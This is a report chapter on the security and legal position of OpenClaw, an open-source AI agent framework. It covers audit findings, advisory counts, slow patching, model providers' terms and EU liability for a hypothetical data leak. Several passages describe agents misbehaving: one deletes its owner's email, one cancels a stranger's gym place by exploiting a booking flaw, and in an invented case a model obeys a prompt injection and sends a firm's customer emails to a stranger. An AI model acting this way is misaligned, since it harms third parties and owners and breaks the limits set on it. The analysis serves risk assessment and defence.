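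All software makers have to decide what to guarantee, and OpenClaw's maintainers could not handle twelve reports a day without written rules. They sometimes fix problems that the rules exclude. For example, the policy doesn't cover gateways on the public internet, but the maintainers changed how the gateway treats connections through a proxy. The trust model is useful for sorting bug reports but is a poor guide to an owner's risk, because an attacker can still steal the owner's files through a route the policy excludes.

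### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw announced the results of an audit by Trail of Bits. According to ClawBeat's AI-generated summary of the announcement, the audit had 24 confirmed flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The maintainers fixed all the "actionable" ones in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

Many of the flaws were permission errors, and a few kinds recurred. Sometimes the limits on a request were lost when the agent carried it out in several steps. For example, if Ben may only read a session, any task the agent starts for him needs the same limit. Sometimes the program had several internal names for the same thing, so its permission checks could give inconsistent results. It also sometimes checked permission for one resource or action, then accessed a different resource or performed a different action. It also failed to recheck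 permissions during long tasks.

Suwansathit and colleagues had described a similar weakness in April. They found that the parts of OpenClaw each used their own rules for whom to trust instead of a shared policy. For example, the connections to 15 chat services each had their own code for checking senders, and several made the same mistake of relying on names that users can change. Since two separate reviews found this pattern, the design is probably at fault. Fixing 24 individual flaws doesn't change that design, so more flaws of this kind are likely.

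The audit was part of a programme that OpenAI sponsors. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in open-source projects, check each finding by hand and help write the patches. OpenAI employs Steinberger and donates to OpenClaw's foundation, so it has an interest in a good result. The programme also advertises OpenAI's models.

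The 24 findings are still credible, because Trail of Bits has its own reputation to protect and most of the projects it reviews in the programme have no such tie to OpenAI. The sponsorship matters more when people draw conclusions from the absence of critical flaws. Trail of Bits and the maintainers agree in advance on where to look, and the maintainers control what becomes public afterwards. The programme's standard offer is one engineer for one week, which isn't long for software of this size. In another project in the programme, reviewers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though it had been audited the year before.

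OpenClaw did well at fixing the flaws that auditors found. Across the 72 codebases in the programme, Trail of Bits has reported 2,055 issues, and maintainers have accepted patches for 472 of them (23%). Two-thirds of the issues still have no patch. Trail of Bits says that AI has made bugs easy to find, and that confirming and fixing them now takes most of the effort.

### Who pays for security work

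OpenClaw gets much of this labour from companies. In his post about the project's security, Steinberger says NVIDIA contributed engineering time, and Microsoft and GitHub helped through a fund for securing open-source software. Tencent has supplied full-time maintainers. OpenAI provides free use of its models and a tool that looks for security flaws. Steinberger used to make every release alone, but now a second foundation employee shares the work and each release needs a sign-off.

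Several of these companies have their own products based on OpenClaw, so they benefit directly when it gets safer. This is healthier than leaving everything to volunteers, but it may also give some companies earlier warning of flaws than ordinary owners get. Tencent, for example, has a direct line for sharing information about vulnerabilities with the project, and Steinberger doesn't say whether the information goes both ways.

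### Why CVE totals can't rank products

By late April 2026, OpenClaw had more than 400 CVEs, including over 100 rated "High" and over 10 rated "Critical", according to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). Comparing these numbers with the totals for Claude Code or Codex doesn't necessarily show which product is safest.

The number of published flaws depends heavily on how many people are looking for them. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his security firm's AI system found 15 of OpenClaw's first 73 published flaws in a couple of weeks. If the firm had spent that time on another agent, OpenClaw's total would have been lower, but its users would have been no safer. AI has also made such searches much cheaper. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Anthropic used Claude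 in October to search 25 open-source projects and found 493 flaws.

Flaws are easier to find in open code because anyone can read it. Developers also differ in what they publish. One project may publish an advisory for every small fix, while another fixes several flaws in a single update without announcing them. A company that runs an agent on its own servers has less need to publish an advisory, because it can fix the agent there without customers having to install anything.

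Totals for OpenClaw differ by source. GitHub showed 535 published advisories at the end of April, around the time IMDA reported over 400 CVEs. A later listing by Corgea, a security scanner company, shows 100 advisories, some marked as duplicates. Not every advisory has a CVE, and databases differ in what they include.

Still, scrutiny only reveals flaws that already exist, so fourteen critical advisories in less than four months is good evidence that OpenClaw's early code was weak. Fort points out that programs such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, have had decades of expert review, while OpenClaw was a few months old and already had tens of thousands of installations. But ranking it against a lab-built agent would require giving the same reviewers equal time and access to the code of both.

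Advisories are more useful for seeing where a product is weak. Of the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, 121 concerned connections to the gateway and 119 concerned the chat channels, so over half were about who can reach the agent. Another 77 concerned the rules for approving commands. Many of those came from the same mistaken assumption that the harness can reliably tell what a command will do from its text.

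### How Anthropic and OpenAI handle reports

Anthropic also depends on outsiders to find flaws. Researchers used its disclosure programme to report the folder-trust flaws in Claude Code, and a third party reported how files could leave Cowork through a permitted address. Anthropic's engineers later published an unusually frank account of both. It explains the wrong assumption behind each failure and includes the internal exercise with the cloud credentials, which the company could have kept private.

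That account is better than most of OpenClaw's advisories for learning how to build a safer agent. It is less useful to someone checking whether their own copy is safe, because it omits which version fixed each flaw and how long users waited for the fix. OpenClaw's advisories usually include the version and often link to the exact code change.

OpenAI's announcement of Patch the Planet focuses mainly on other people's software. OpenAI's researchers and partners found flaws in Linux, Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and the company is withholding technical details while the makers fix them. For OpenAI's own agents, how much outsiders can see depends on where the code runs. Anyone can read the changes to Codex's open-source command-line program. OpenAI hosts each Dot's computer, so it can fix a flaw for every user at once, but outsiders may never learn that the flaw existed.

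Both labs decide what counts as a flaw in their own products, as OpenClaw's maintainers do. The main advantage for their users is that each lab runs much of its service and can fix that part itself, so fewer repairs depend on the user.

### Frequent releases and slow updates

OpenClaw's maintainers release fixes quickly, but an owner who wants one fix usually gets many other changes with it. Version 2026.9.1 alone contained 1,186 pull requests from 281 contributors, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes*. If an update stops the gateway from restarting, an owner who is away from home loses the agent until they get back, so some owners understandably put updates off. To reduce this risk, version 2026.9.1 stops an update when it detects a problem that would prevent a restart.

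Since the summer, owners have also had a slower release channel. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* introduces monthly "extended-stable" releases, which receive security and reliability fixes from later versions. The first, 2026.6.33, was based on 2026.6.11. Owners have to opt in to this channel, and the basic installation command doesn't make the choice permanent.

ClawBeat's summary calls 2026.7.33, one of the versions with the audit fixes, an "LTS" (long-term support) release. OpenClaw describes the extended-stable releases only as a step towards LTS. It supports each one for at least a month, until the next appears, whereas long-term support for business software often lasts years. If a company takes three months to approve new software, support for the version it is reviewing could end before it finishes.

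Security advice can slow updates too. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* recommends turning off automatic downloads from npm, the public package registry that distributes OpenClaw, and reviewing every package before installing it. This protects against a malicious update, but few owners could properly review a release with more than a thousand changes. People who get OpenClaw through a Linux distribution also have to wait for the separate maintainers who package it. NixOS, for example, tracks OpenClaw's advisories against its own packaged copy.

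The best evidence on unpatched installations concerns CVE-2026-25253, the OpenClaw flaw that leaked the gateway token. OpenClaw released a fix on 29 January, and the flaw became public on 3 February. That day, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reported more than 17,500 vulnerable installations on the internet. Their owners had had five days to update but probably didn't know it was urgent.

According to HEAL Security, SecurityScorecard found that 78% of the exposed installations it saw still carried the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, which means they predated the fix. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports from the same research that attackers could run commands on 12,812 installations and that 63% of all those observed were "exploitable". The two figures must describe different groups, because 12,812 is about 32% of the 40,214 installations SecurityScorecard counted.

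These figures cover only gateways that scanners could see from the internet. Owners who left a control panel exposed may well be slower to update, so the share of unpatched installations was probably lower among private gateways. The figures are also ten months old. But an installation that nobody has updated since January lacks the fixes for nearly every OpenClaw flaw in the published advisories, however quickly the maintainers wrote those fixes.

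## What the model providers' terms require of outside frameworks

An OpenClaw installation that nobody has updated since January still sends its requests to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, unless the owner runs a model at home. That company has a contract with the owner and can refuse the requests, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers can only publish a fix and hope that people install it. However, Anthropic's terms deal mainly with who may use Claude, for what and at what price, and hardly cover how safely the owner has set up the agent.

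### API keys and subscriptions

Owners can pay for model access through an API key or a consumer subscription. With an API key, the harness sends the key with each request, and the provider charges for the amount of text going in and out. With a subscription, the owner pays a fixed monthly fee and signs in on the provider's page. The provider then gives the harness a token that lets it use the plan's allowance.

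Whether an owner pays per use or a fixed fee matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent keeps working when its owner is away. OpenClaw's early heartbeat started 48 runs a day, and an owner with an API key paid for every one. With a fixed-fee subscription, the provider bears that cost until the allowance runs out. A thief who steals an API key can run up a bill as high as the account's spending limit, while one who steals a subscription token can normally use only what is left of the allowance.

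At Anthropic, the two also come with different contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover personal plans:

| | API key | Personal subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Price | By use | Fixed fee, with usage limits |
| Automated use | Allowed | Only where Anthropic explicitly permits it |
| Use by other people | Allowed, including in the customer's own products | Not allowed |
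| Training on the conversations | Not allowed | Allowed unless the user opts out, and in some cases even then |

Anthropic's commercial terms exclude consumer use, but its consumer terms say that the commercial terms apply to anyone with an API key. Someone who uses an API key to run OpenClaw at home and book dentist appointments is therefore formally a business customer. The commercial terms have also been unusually stable. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, which tracks changes to the document, still showed the date 17 June 2025 at its last capture in October 2026.

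### What the owner agrees to

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits text to its models, including people who use them through another company's product, so it still covers an owner who uses Claude through OpenClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers are in a different position, because they write the program but don't send the owner's requests. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, with new examples for Claude's longer and more independent work.

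The central rule for agents is that users must make sure the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including when those agents act through tools, browsers and connected accounts. It makes no exception for an agent that misunderstood its instructions or followed a prompt injection. If a malicious skill makes Ana's agent send spam, Ana is responsible to Anthropic for it.

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer is also responsible for all activity and fees on the account and must promptly tell Anthropic if someone has compromised it. The owner of a stolen key is therefore billed for the thief's usage unless the provider chooses to forgive the charges, as OpenAI did after the OpenCode leak. OpenAI's default position looks similar. In a version of its agreement for government buyers, OpenAI charges for usage as it calculates it, and metering doesn't distinguish a thief's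 usage from the owner's. The 2025 text of OpenAI's standard agreement also bars API customers from buying, selling or transferring keys, and from getting around rate limits.

Anthropic's customers also guarantee that they have all the rights and permissions needed to submit their inputs, which fits personal agents badly. In the dentist example, those inputs include other people's emails that the deployer hadn't looked at, and few owners could honestly say they had everyone's permission.

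The consumer terms also forbid users from making their accounts available to someone else. Ana would break this rule if Ben's requests ran on her personal Claude plan in a shared session. The same arrangement is allowed with an API key.

Anthropic also requires consumer-facing agents that communicate with "external users" to disclose that they are AI. It isn't obvious that a dental receptionist counts as a user of Ana's agent. A broader rule against convincing people that they are dealing with a human probably covers an agent that writes in its owner's name and denies being an AI, but it is less clear whether the rule covers an ordinary email signed "Ana".

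### How Anthropic's rules on subscriptions changed in 2026

Early in the year, many people ran outside harnesses on a Claude subscription, and some of those programs identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. On 9 January, Anthropic began blocking programs that did this, according to AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS changes 2025*.

The larger change came on 4 April, with about a day's notice. An email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* told subscribers that their plans' limits would no longer cover outside harnesses, including OpenClaw. To keep using them, subscribers could pay extra on top of their plan or switch to an API key. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher.

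That figure is plausible for a heavy user who had been paying $20 a month. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst and self-described demanding user puts the metered cost of their agent at $25 to $50 a day, or roughly $750 to $1,500 a month.

In May, Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, each plan would include a separate monthly credit for outside agents, with usage charged at API rates. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reports that unused credit would expire and that users who ran out couldn't fall back on their ordinary allowance. The credit ranged from $20 to $200, so the largest would have lasted the Forrester analyst four to eight days. The change meant less usage for some subscribers. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its users that running Claude Code inside the editor would use up the credit instead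 of counting towards their normal limits.

Anthropic paused the planned change on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that "for now" nothing has changed and that third-party apps still draw on users' subscription limits. On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, but not to Pro.

### What applies now

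The June notice is hard to reconcile with the April email, which said that the limits no longer covered OpenClaw. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, the page of rules for Claude Code. The page's November 2026 version says subscription sign-in is for Claude Code and Anthropic's other native applications. Outside developers may not offer a Claude.ai login in their own programs, send requests through their users' plans, or collect and store the login tokens. The main part of this rule was on the page by 9 July, a few weeks after the pause, when Vexa's *Model credentials licensing* quoted it. The November Usage Policy separately prohibits services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which program is sending them.

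In the June notice, "third-party apps" most likely means programs, such as Zed, that use the user's own login to run Claude Code itself or Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on it. On this reading, a harness that takes the subscription token and sends its own requests would still fall under the April rule. This is an inference that Anthropic has not confirmed.

OpenClaw owners are clearly allowed to use an API key. Those on a Max, Ultra or Team plan can probably pay for some of that use with the October credits, which cover the API in general. The one fairly safe way to use the subscription itself is to have OpenClaw run an unmodified copy of Claude Code that the owner has personally signed in to. Anthropic expressly permits users to do this even when another company's platform hosts Claude Code. Any other use of a subscription login depends on a notice that begins "for now", and Anthropic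 reserves the right to enforce its login rules without warning.

OpenAI took the opposite approach in April. Virtual Uncle, a consumer technology site, reported that Codex subscriptions still worked in outside harnesses and that OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux publicly endorsed this on the day of Anthropic's change. An employee's post is a weaker assurance than a contract term, so owners who moved to OpenAI for this reason could face the same change if OpenAI finds the arrangement too expensive.

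### Cost or favouritism

Anthropic explained in April that it had limited capacity and was giving priority to its own products and its API customers. VentureBeat adds a technical reason, which is that outside harnesses can make less use of prompt caching. Each call repeats most of the previous one, so the provider can store its work on the unchanged beginning and reuse it. Anthropic designed Claude Code and Cowork to reuse as much of this work as possible. If an outside harness changes something near the start of the context on each call, even the date, the provider has to process everything after it again.

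Fixed fees also depend on most subscribers leaving part of their allowance unused. People who chat with Claude at work leave some unused, but an agent that wakes every half hour may use it all. According to Anthropic's legal page, the advertised limits assume ordinary, individual use.

Steinberger called the April decision a betrayal of open-source developers, according to The Next Web. Gaugr, a software company's blog, reports a more specific complaint that Anthropic copied popular features from outside tools into its own products and then shut those tools out. Steinberger had joined OpenAI two months earlier, so he wasn't neutral. He also conceded that Anthropic had handled the change better than it might have. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had contributed code to OpenClaw to reduce its costs.

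Cherny's contribution is decent evidence that the cost problem was real, but it doesn't explain why the rule depends on who made the harness. Anthropic could have counted expensive requests more heavily against a subscriber's allowance, whichever program sent them, and an efficient outside harness would then have competed with Claude Code on equal terms. Instead, in April a subscriber had to pay extra to use Claude in OpenClaw but not in Claude Code. Anthropic had no duty to subsidise a competitor, but the developers are right that the rule favoured its own product.

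The price also affects safety, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Virtual Uncle advised owners who switched to an API key to choose Sonnet over the more expensive Opus. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' tests, that change may reduce protection only slightly, but an owner who moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2.6 to save money would have been much more exposed.

### What a provider can see and stop

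Because the provider receives the agent's whole context, it can look for signs of fraud or hacking in the requests. Anthropic can block an output as the model produces it, warn users, slow their access, or suspend or close their accounts. API customers have to cooperate with reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service. The rule against misrepresenting the program helps a provider tell whether one owner or one harness is causing odd behaviour.

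Much of what earlier sections covered happens outside those requests. A provider can see that an agent has a tool for running commands, but usually not whether the commands run in a sandbox or whether a person approved them. It can't see whether the gateway accepts connections from the internet, whether the owner has installed last month's fixes, or who else can open the file that holds the keys.

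A provider also cannot repair the problems it does notice. Anthropic could have cancelled the API keys that O'Reilly found in open gateways in January, which would have blocked new requests to Claude with those keys. But the gateways would have stayed open, and the Telegram tokens in them would still have worked. The owner of a gateway could also have connected it to another company's model that afternoon.

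Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer's access for breaking the rules, or if serving that customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice but accepts no liability for the consequences. A suspension could stop an agent running overnight partway through a job, for example after it has cancelled one appointment but before it has booked the next.

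*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for developers, warns that a company can lose its administrator accounts while its API keys keep working and the charges continue. It recommends keeping spending alerts and a second provider outside the first provider's control. The post also cites Anthropic's figure of 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, so it can't be used to estimate an OpenClaw owner's risk of losing an account. Anthropic's January measure targeted programs rather than people, and an owner could regain access to Claude by switching to an API key.

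### Usage policies as safety rules

Anthropic's usage policy doesn't require owners to configure frameworks carefully, though such a requirement might make them safer. It sets no general minimum for sandboxing, approval of an agent's actions or storage of secrets. The legal page explicitly lets API customers manage their own keys, whether in a secrets manager or in a machine image. Its one strict rule about storing credentials, the ban on outside developers holding Claude.ai logins, restricts who may keep them but sets no standard for how securely they are kept.

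Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* has the same emphasis. Its examples are deliberate uses of an agent, such as tracking someone's online activity without consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) likewise describe the aim as safe use while "maximizing your control", and present the policies as one safeguard among several.

Of the three incidents with unattended agents, only one clearly broke rules of this kind. Summer Yue's agent deleted her own email, which breaks no rule about harmful use. Jack Luo's dating profile probably didn't break one either, since people on MoltMatch know that agents represent their owners there. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym place broke two rules in the November policy, which forbids exploiting a flaw in a system without its owner's permission and getting around another service's restrictions. But to enforce those rules, Anthropic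 would have had to notice the cancellation among thousands of ordinary bookings, and the other customer would already have lost the place.

Anthropic sets technical minimums when Claude controls machinery that could hurt someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and limits such as those on speed and force must work independently of the model's output. Similar reasoning supports a sandbox and an off switch that the agent can't reach. The policy also requires a qualified person to review certain recommendations before anyone acts on them, such as rejecting a tenant or a job applicant. An owner who uses OpenClaw for either purpose has to follow that rule, but it covers only the decision, not the commands the agent runs along the way.

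Anthropic set rules for customers' robot arms even though it can't inspect them, so its inability to check an owner's settings is a weak defence of leaving ordinary agents out. A better defence is that a machine can injure people, while most errands, like the dentist booking, risk nothing worse than a missed appointment. But OpenClaw's defaults give the agent access to far more than a calendar, so its mistakes could be more serious.

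If a provider alone decided which harnesses met a required minimum, it would have another way to favour its own product. Anthropic could avoid this by requiring a result, such as a limit on file access that the model can't change, and accepting any harness that achieves it. Such a rule would probably change what framework developers ship more than what owners do, since someone who never opens OpenClaw's settings is unlikely to have read Anthropic's terms.

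## Who answers for a leak in contract and in law

When an agent goes wrong, the provider's terms determine only what the owner owes the provider. The owner's duties to everyone else, such as the people whose emails the agent has read, come mainly from data protection law, under which the cause of a leak matters less than one might expect.

Take an invented case. Fennel Kitchens is an eight-person firm in Dublin that runs OpenClaw on an office computer. The agent uses Claude, through an API key, to sort enquiries in the firm's mailbox. One weekend, emails from 600 customers reach a stranger. Most contain a home address, and some mention when the house will be empty. The table gives the likely position under EU law for four possible causes:

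| Cause | Fennel | OpenClaw's foundation | Skill author | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting | Owes customers notice and probably compensation | Owes nothing | Not involved | Owes nothing |
| Flaw in OpenClaw | Owes notice, and compensation unless its security was adequate | May owe EU authorities a report, but probably no damages | Not involved | Owes nothing |
| Malicious skill | The same as for a flaw | Must act once it knows about the skill | Owes damages to Fennel and its customers | Owes nothing |
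| Prompt injection that the model obeyed | The same as for a flaw | Probably owes nothing | Not involved | Owes Fennel a capped sum at most, and only for a broken promise |

### What the firm owes whatever the cause

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Fennel decided to let an agent read its customers' emails, so Fennel is the controller. Anthropic, which handles the emails on Fennel's behalf, is normally a "processor", which has narrower duties defined in a contract. OpenClaw's maintainers are neither, because the program runs on Fennel's computer and they never receive the emails.

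A controller must protect personal data with security that suits the risk. It must report a leak to the national data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A leak of addresses combined with holiday dates probably poses a high risk. The 72-hour limit comes from the regulation's original 2016 text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk leaks, so a firm should check the current version.

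The notice has to describe what happened and roughly how many people it affects, which Fennel can work out only from its records. IMDA warned in May that OpenClaw by default kept its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so an owner who restarts the machine could erase some of the evidence. The conversation transcripts would survive, but they may not show everything a script did. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also warns, in *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*, that agents may process regulated data without logging it.

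Customers can claim compensation for financial loss and for distress. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a leak doesn't by itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate. The authority can also fine the firm for poor security, up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines must be proportionate, so an eight-person firm would face far less.

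Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and its regulator takes the same view of agents. *Agentic AI security risks*, a survey by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the regulator considers organisations fully responsible for compliance when they develop, deploy or integrate agents. The regulator also noted that it can be unclear who is controller and who is processor when several companies supply parts of one agent. Fennel's case is fairly simple because it runs the program itself. If Fennel rented a hosted copy of OpenClaw, the host would also hold the emails and would normally be another processor.

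### When the owner is a private person

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. The deployer who texted an agent to book the dentist would therefore have no GDPR obligations to the receptionist, even if the agent leaked the receptionist's email.

This exemption doesn't cover Ana's agent when it reads her work mailbox, because that isn't a household activity, and her employer would normally be the controller. In 2003, the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a woman who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page. An owner could lose the exemption in the same way, perhaps without knowing it, if their agent posts a friend's details on an open site such as Moltbook. The exemption covers only the owner, so a model provider still has its own duties when it processes a private person's messages.

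### A wrong setting

In the first version, Fennel's owner changed the agent's WhatsApp setting to admit everyone so that new customers could write to it. The agent could still search the whole mailbox, and when a stranger asked about other people's kitchens, it answered.

Fennel would struggle to show that its security was adequate, because its owner turned off the OpenClaw default that would have sent the stranger a pairing code. The software worked as documented, and Anthropic processed what looked like an ordinary request from its customer. If a consultant had chosen the setting, Fennel might recover its losses from the consultant, but it would still have to answer to its customers first.

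The result would be much the same if Fennel had kept the default settings and one of them had caused the leak, for example by letting the agent run a harmful command outside a sandbox. The controller has a duty to secure the emails no matter who chose the settings, so a firm can't satisfy that duty by pointing out that it used the defaults.

### A flaw in OpenClaw

In the second version, Fennel had sensible settings, but a faulty permission check let an outsider read its sessions. If the maintainers had released a fix in September and Fennel hadn't installed it by December, its defence would be weak. If attackers used the flaw before anyone else knew about it, Fennel could argue that it had acted as a careful firm would.

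Fennel would get little from the maintainers either way. OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes the authors' liability for "any claim, damages or other liability" connected with it. Fennel accepted these terms when it installed the program, and it paid nothing.

The disclaimer binds only people who accept the licence, which Fennel's customers never did. They could in principle sue the maintainers for negligence, but they would have to persuade a court that the developers of a free program owe a duty of care to strangers whose data other people put into it. Courts in many countries also won't let a disclaimer excuse deliberate harm, and some won't let it excuse gross negligence. A licence also can't cancel duties that the maintainers owe the authorities under statute.

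### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of OpenClaw's foundation

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and hardware that businesses supply in the EU. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, with lighter duties for open-source software stewards. According to the definition quoted in OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025), a steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to free software "intended for commercial activities" and keeps it viable.

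OpenClaw's foundation very probably fits. It pays staff to develop the program, and NVIDIA and Tencent contribute work to it while offering products built on it. The Act's preamble treats regular contributions or funding from such companies as showing that the software is meant for commercial use.

The foundation is probably not a manufacturer, because it gives OpenClaw away. The donations it receives complicate this slightly, since the Act's preamble lists donations above a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. The Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that asking for donations doesn't show an intention to profit, even if they exceed the costs, unless they amount to a price for access. Anyone can download OpenClaw without donating, so OpenAI's money doesn't look like a price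 for access.

Individuals have even fewer duties. Contributors who don't control releases aren't responsible for the product. The Eclipse Foundation's *CRA FAQ*, a draft by an open-source working group, explains that a person working alone can't be a steward because the law requires an organisation. So if Steinberger had kept running OpenClaw as an individual, without charging for it, he would have had no duties under the Act.

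A steward must keep a written security policy that covers how developers handle flaws, and must cooperate with the authorities on request. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. OpenClaw already publishes a security policy and targets for fixing flaws, which should make much of this easy. The Act doesn't require a steward to turn on a sandbox or any other protection by default, and authorities can't fine a steward for breaking the Act.

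### Reporting since September 2026

Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website:

| Report | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
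| Fuller notice | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround | Within a month of the fuller notice |

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's page *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting deadline for a serious flaw starts only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that someone is exploiting it. The duty to report covers products already on the market, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports. Making a report doesn't in itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

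It is less clear when stewards have to start reporting. The Eclipse Foundation's draft gives September 2026 for them too, but *Art. 24 CRA*, a page by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives 11 December 2027 as the starting date for Article 24, which extends the reporting duty to stewards. The Act's text supports the later date, because it brings forward only the article on manufacturers' reports and an unrelated chapter. OpenClaw's foundation would be safer reporting now anyway, since authorities accept voluntary reports.

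Fennel might not hear about the flaw from any of this. Manufacturers must warn affected users as well as the authorities, but stewards must warn users only when a severe incident affects the systems they provide for development. Fennel would still depend on OpenClaw's published advisories.

### Companies that sell agents built on OpenClaw

The Act is much stricter with companies that charge for software. Microsoft's Scout agents use OpenClaw code in a commercial product, so Microsoft would be the manufacturer of any version it supplies for customers to install. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer's products must have no known exploitable flaws when they reach the market and be secure by default. The manufacturer must also check the free components it uses and report any flaws it finds to their maintainers. It must normally fix flaws in its products for at least five years.

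Several of OpenClaw's choices would be hard to defend under these rules. Its sandbox is off by default, and its secret store is unencrypted, although the Act gives encryption as an example of how to protect stored data. Manufacturers should also release security fixes separately from new features where they can, and OpenClaw often ships the two together. A company that sells a product based on OpenClaw would have to change these choices or show from a risk assessment that it didn't need to. Its customers would benefit from any changes, but people who install the free version would benefit only if the company contributed them back to the project.

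Anthropic and OpenAI probably count as manufacturers of Claude Code and Codex under the Act, because users install both programs on their own computers and both companies earn money from the models behind them. Orrick notes that free software can count as commercial when its maker uses it to monetise another service, so publishing Codex's source code wouldn't necessarily exempt OpenAI. The Act mostly doesn't cover software that runs only on a company's servers, so at least some hosted versions of OpenClaw fall outside it.

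None of these duties gives Fennel's customers money directly. They are duties to the public that authorities enforce, although the Act allows group actions on behalf of consumers.

### Why the new product liability rules don't help much

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does provide compensation, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't careless. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act adds that a missing security update can be enough to make a manufacturer liable. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

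The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so OpenClaw's foundation is probably exempt. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in it. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, from March, source code alone isn't a product under the directive, though its supplier may still be liable under national law. This separate exception probably matters less for a program that people install and run.

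Even with a commercial product, the directive wouldn't cover Fennel's leak. Individuals can claim under it for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. A breach of privacy isn't enough by itself, and a company can't claim for its own losses. Someone whose paid agent wiped their family photos might therefore have a claim, but 600 people whose emails reached a stranger would have to rely on the GDPR.

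### A malicious skill

In the third version, Fennel installed a skill for drafting quotes, and the skill's script sent a copy of the mailbox to the skill's author. The author would owe damages to both Fennel and its customers, and would very likely have committed a crime. But Fennel would first have to find the author, who may not have given a real name, because in early February publishing on ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old.

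Fennel might bring a claim against ClawHub instead, but hosting software in an open repository doesn't make the host its supplier under the Cyber Resilience Act. EU law also generally protects a host from liability for illegal material until it knows about it. This would change if someone had reported the skill and the moderators had left it up. A user's report could therefore help a later victim's claim as well as get the skill removed.

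The firm's defence would depend on how it chose the skill. A "Pass" from ClawHub's audit would help only a little. An authority might reasonably ask why a kitchen firm ran a stranger's script outside a sandbox on the computer that held its customers' emails. If the skill's author had been careless rather than malicious, and had given the skill away, the skill's licence would probably contain a disclaimer much like OpenClaw's.

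### A prompt injection that the model obeyed

In the last version, Claude followed instructions hidden in one enquiry and sent out the emails. The person who wrote the enquiry is the main wrongdoer and may be as hard to find as the skill author.

Anthropic is most involved in this version, since its model produced the tool call, but Fennel would still have a weak claim against it. Anthropic publishes test results in which some attacks succeed, so Fennel could hardly say it was promised a model that resists them all. Business software contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the rest at around a year's fees. If Fennel pays €60 a month and its 600 customers each receive €200, such a cap would be €720, or 0.6% of the €120,000 loss.

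A cap on what Anthropic owes Fennel doesn't bind the customers, who could try to claim from Anthropic directly. The GDPR makes a processor liable if it breaks its own duties or acts outside the controller's lawful instructions. A customer could argue that Claude acted outside those instructions when it obeyed a stranger. Anthropic could answer that Fennel had asked it to process whatever text the harness sent, and that OpenClaw sent the text from Fennel's computer. Anthropic's argument seems stronger for an outside harness than for Cowork, where Anthropic supplies the harness too.

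Under OpenClaw's trust model, this leak probably wouldn't count as a flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability more broadly, to include any weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit. A company that sells an agent based on OpenClaw therefore couldn't safely rely on the project's trust model when deciding whether to report a successful prompt injection.

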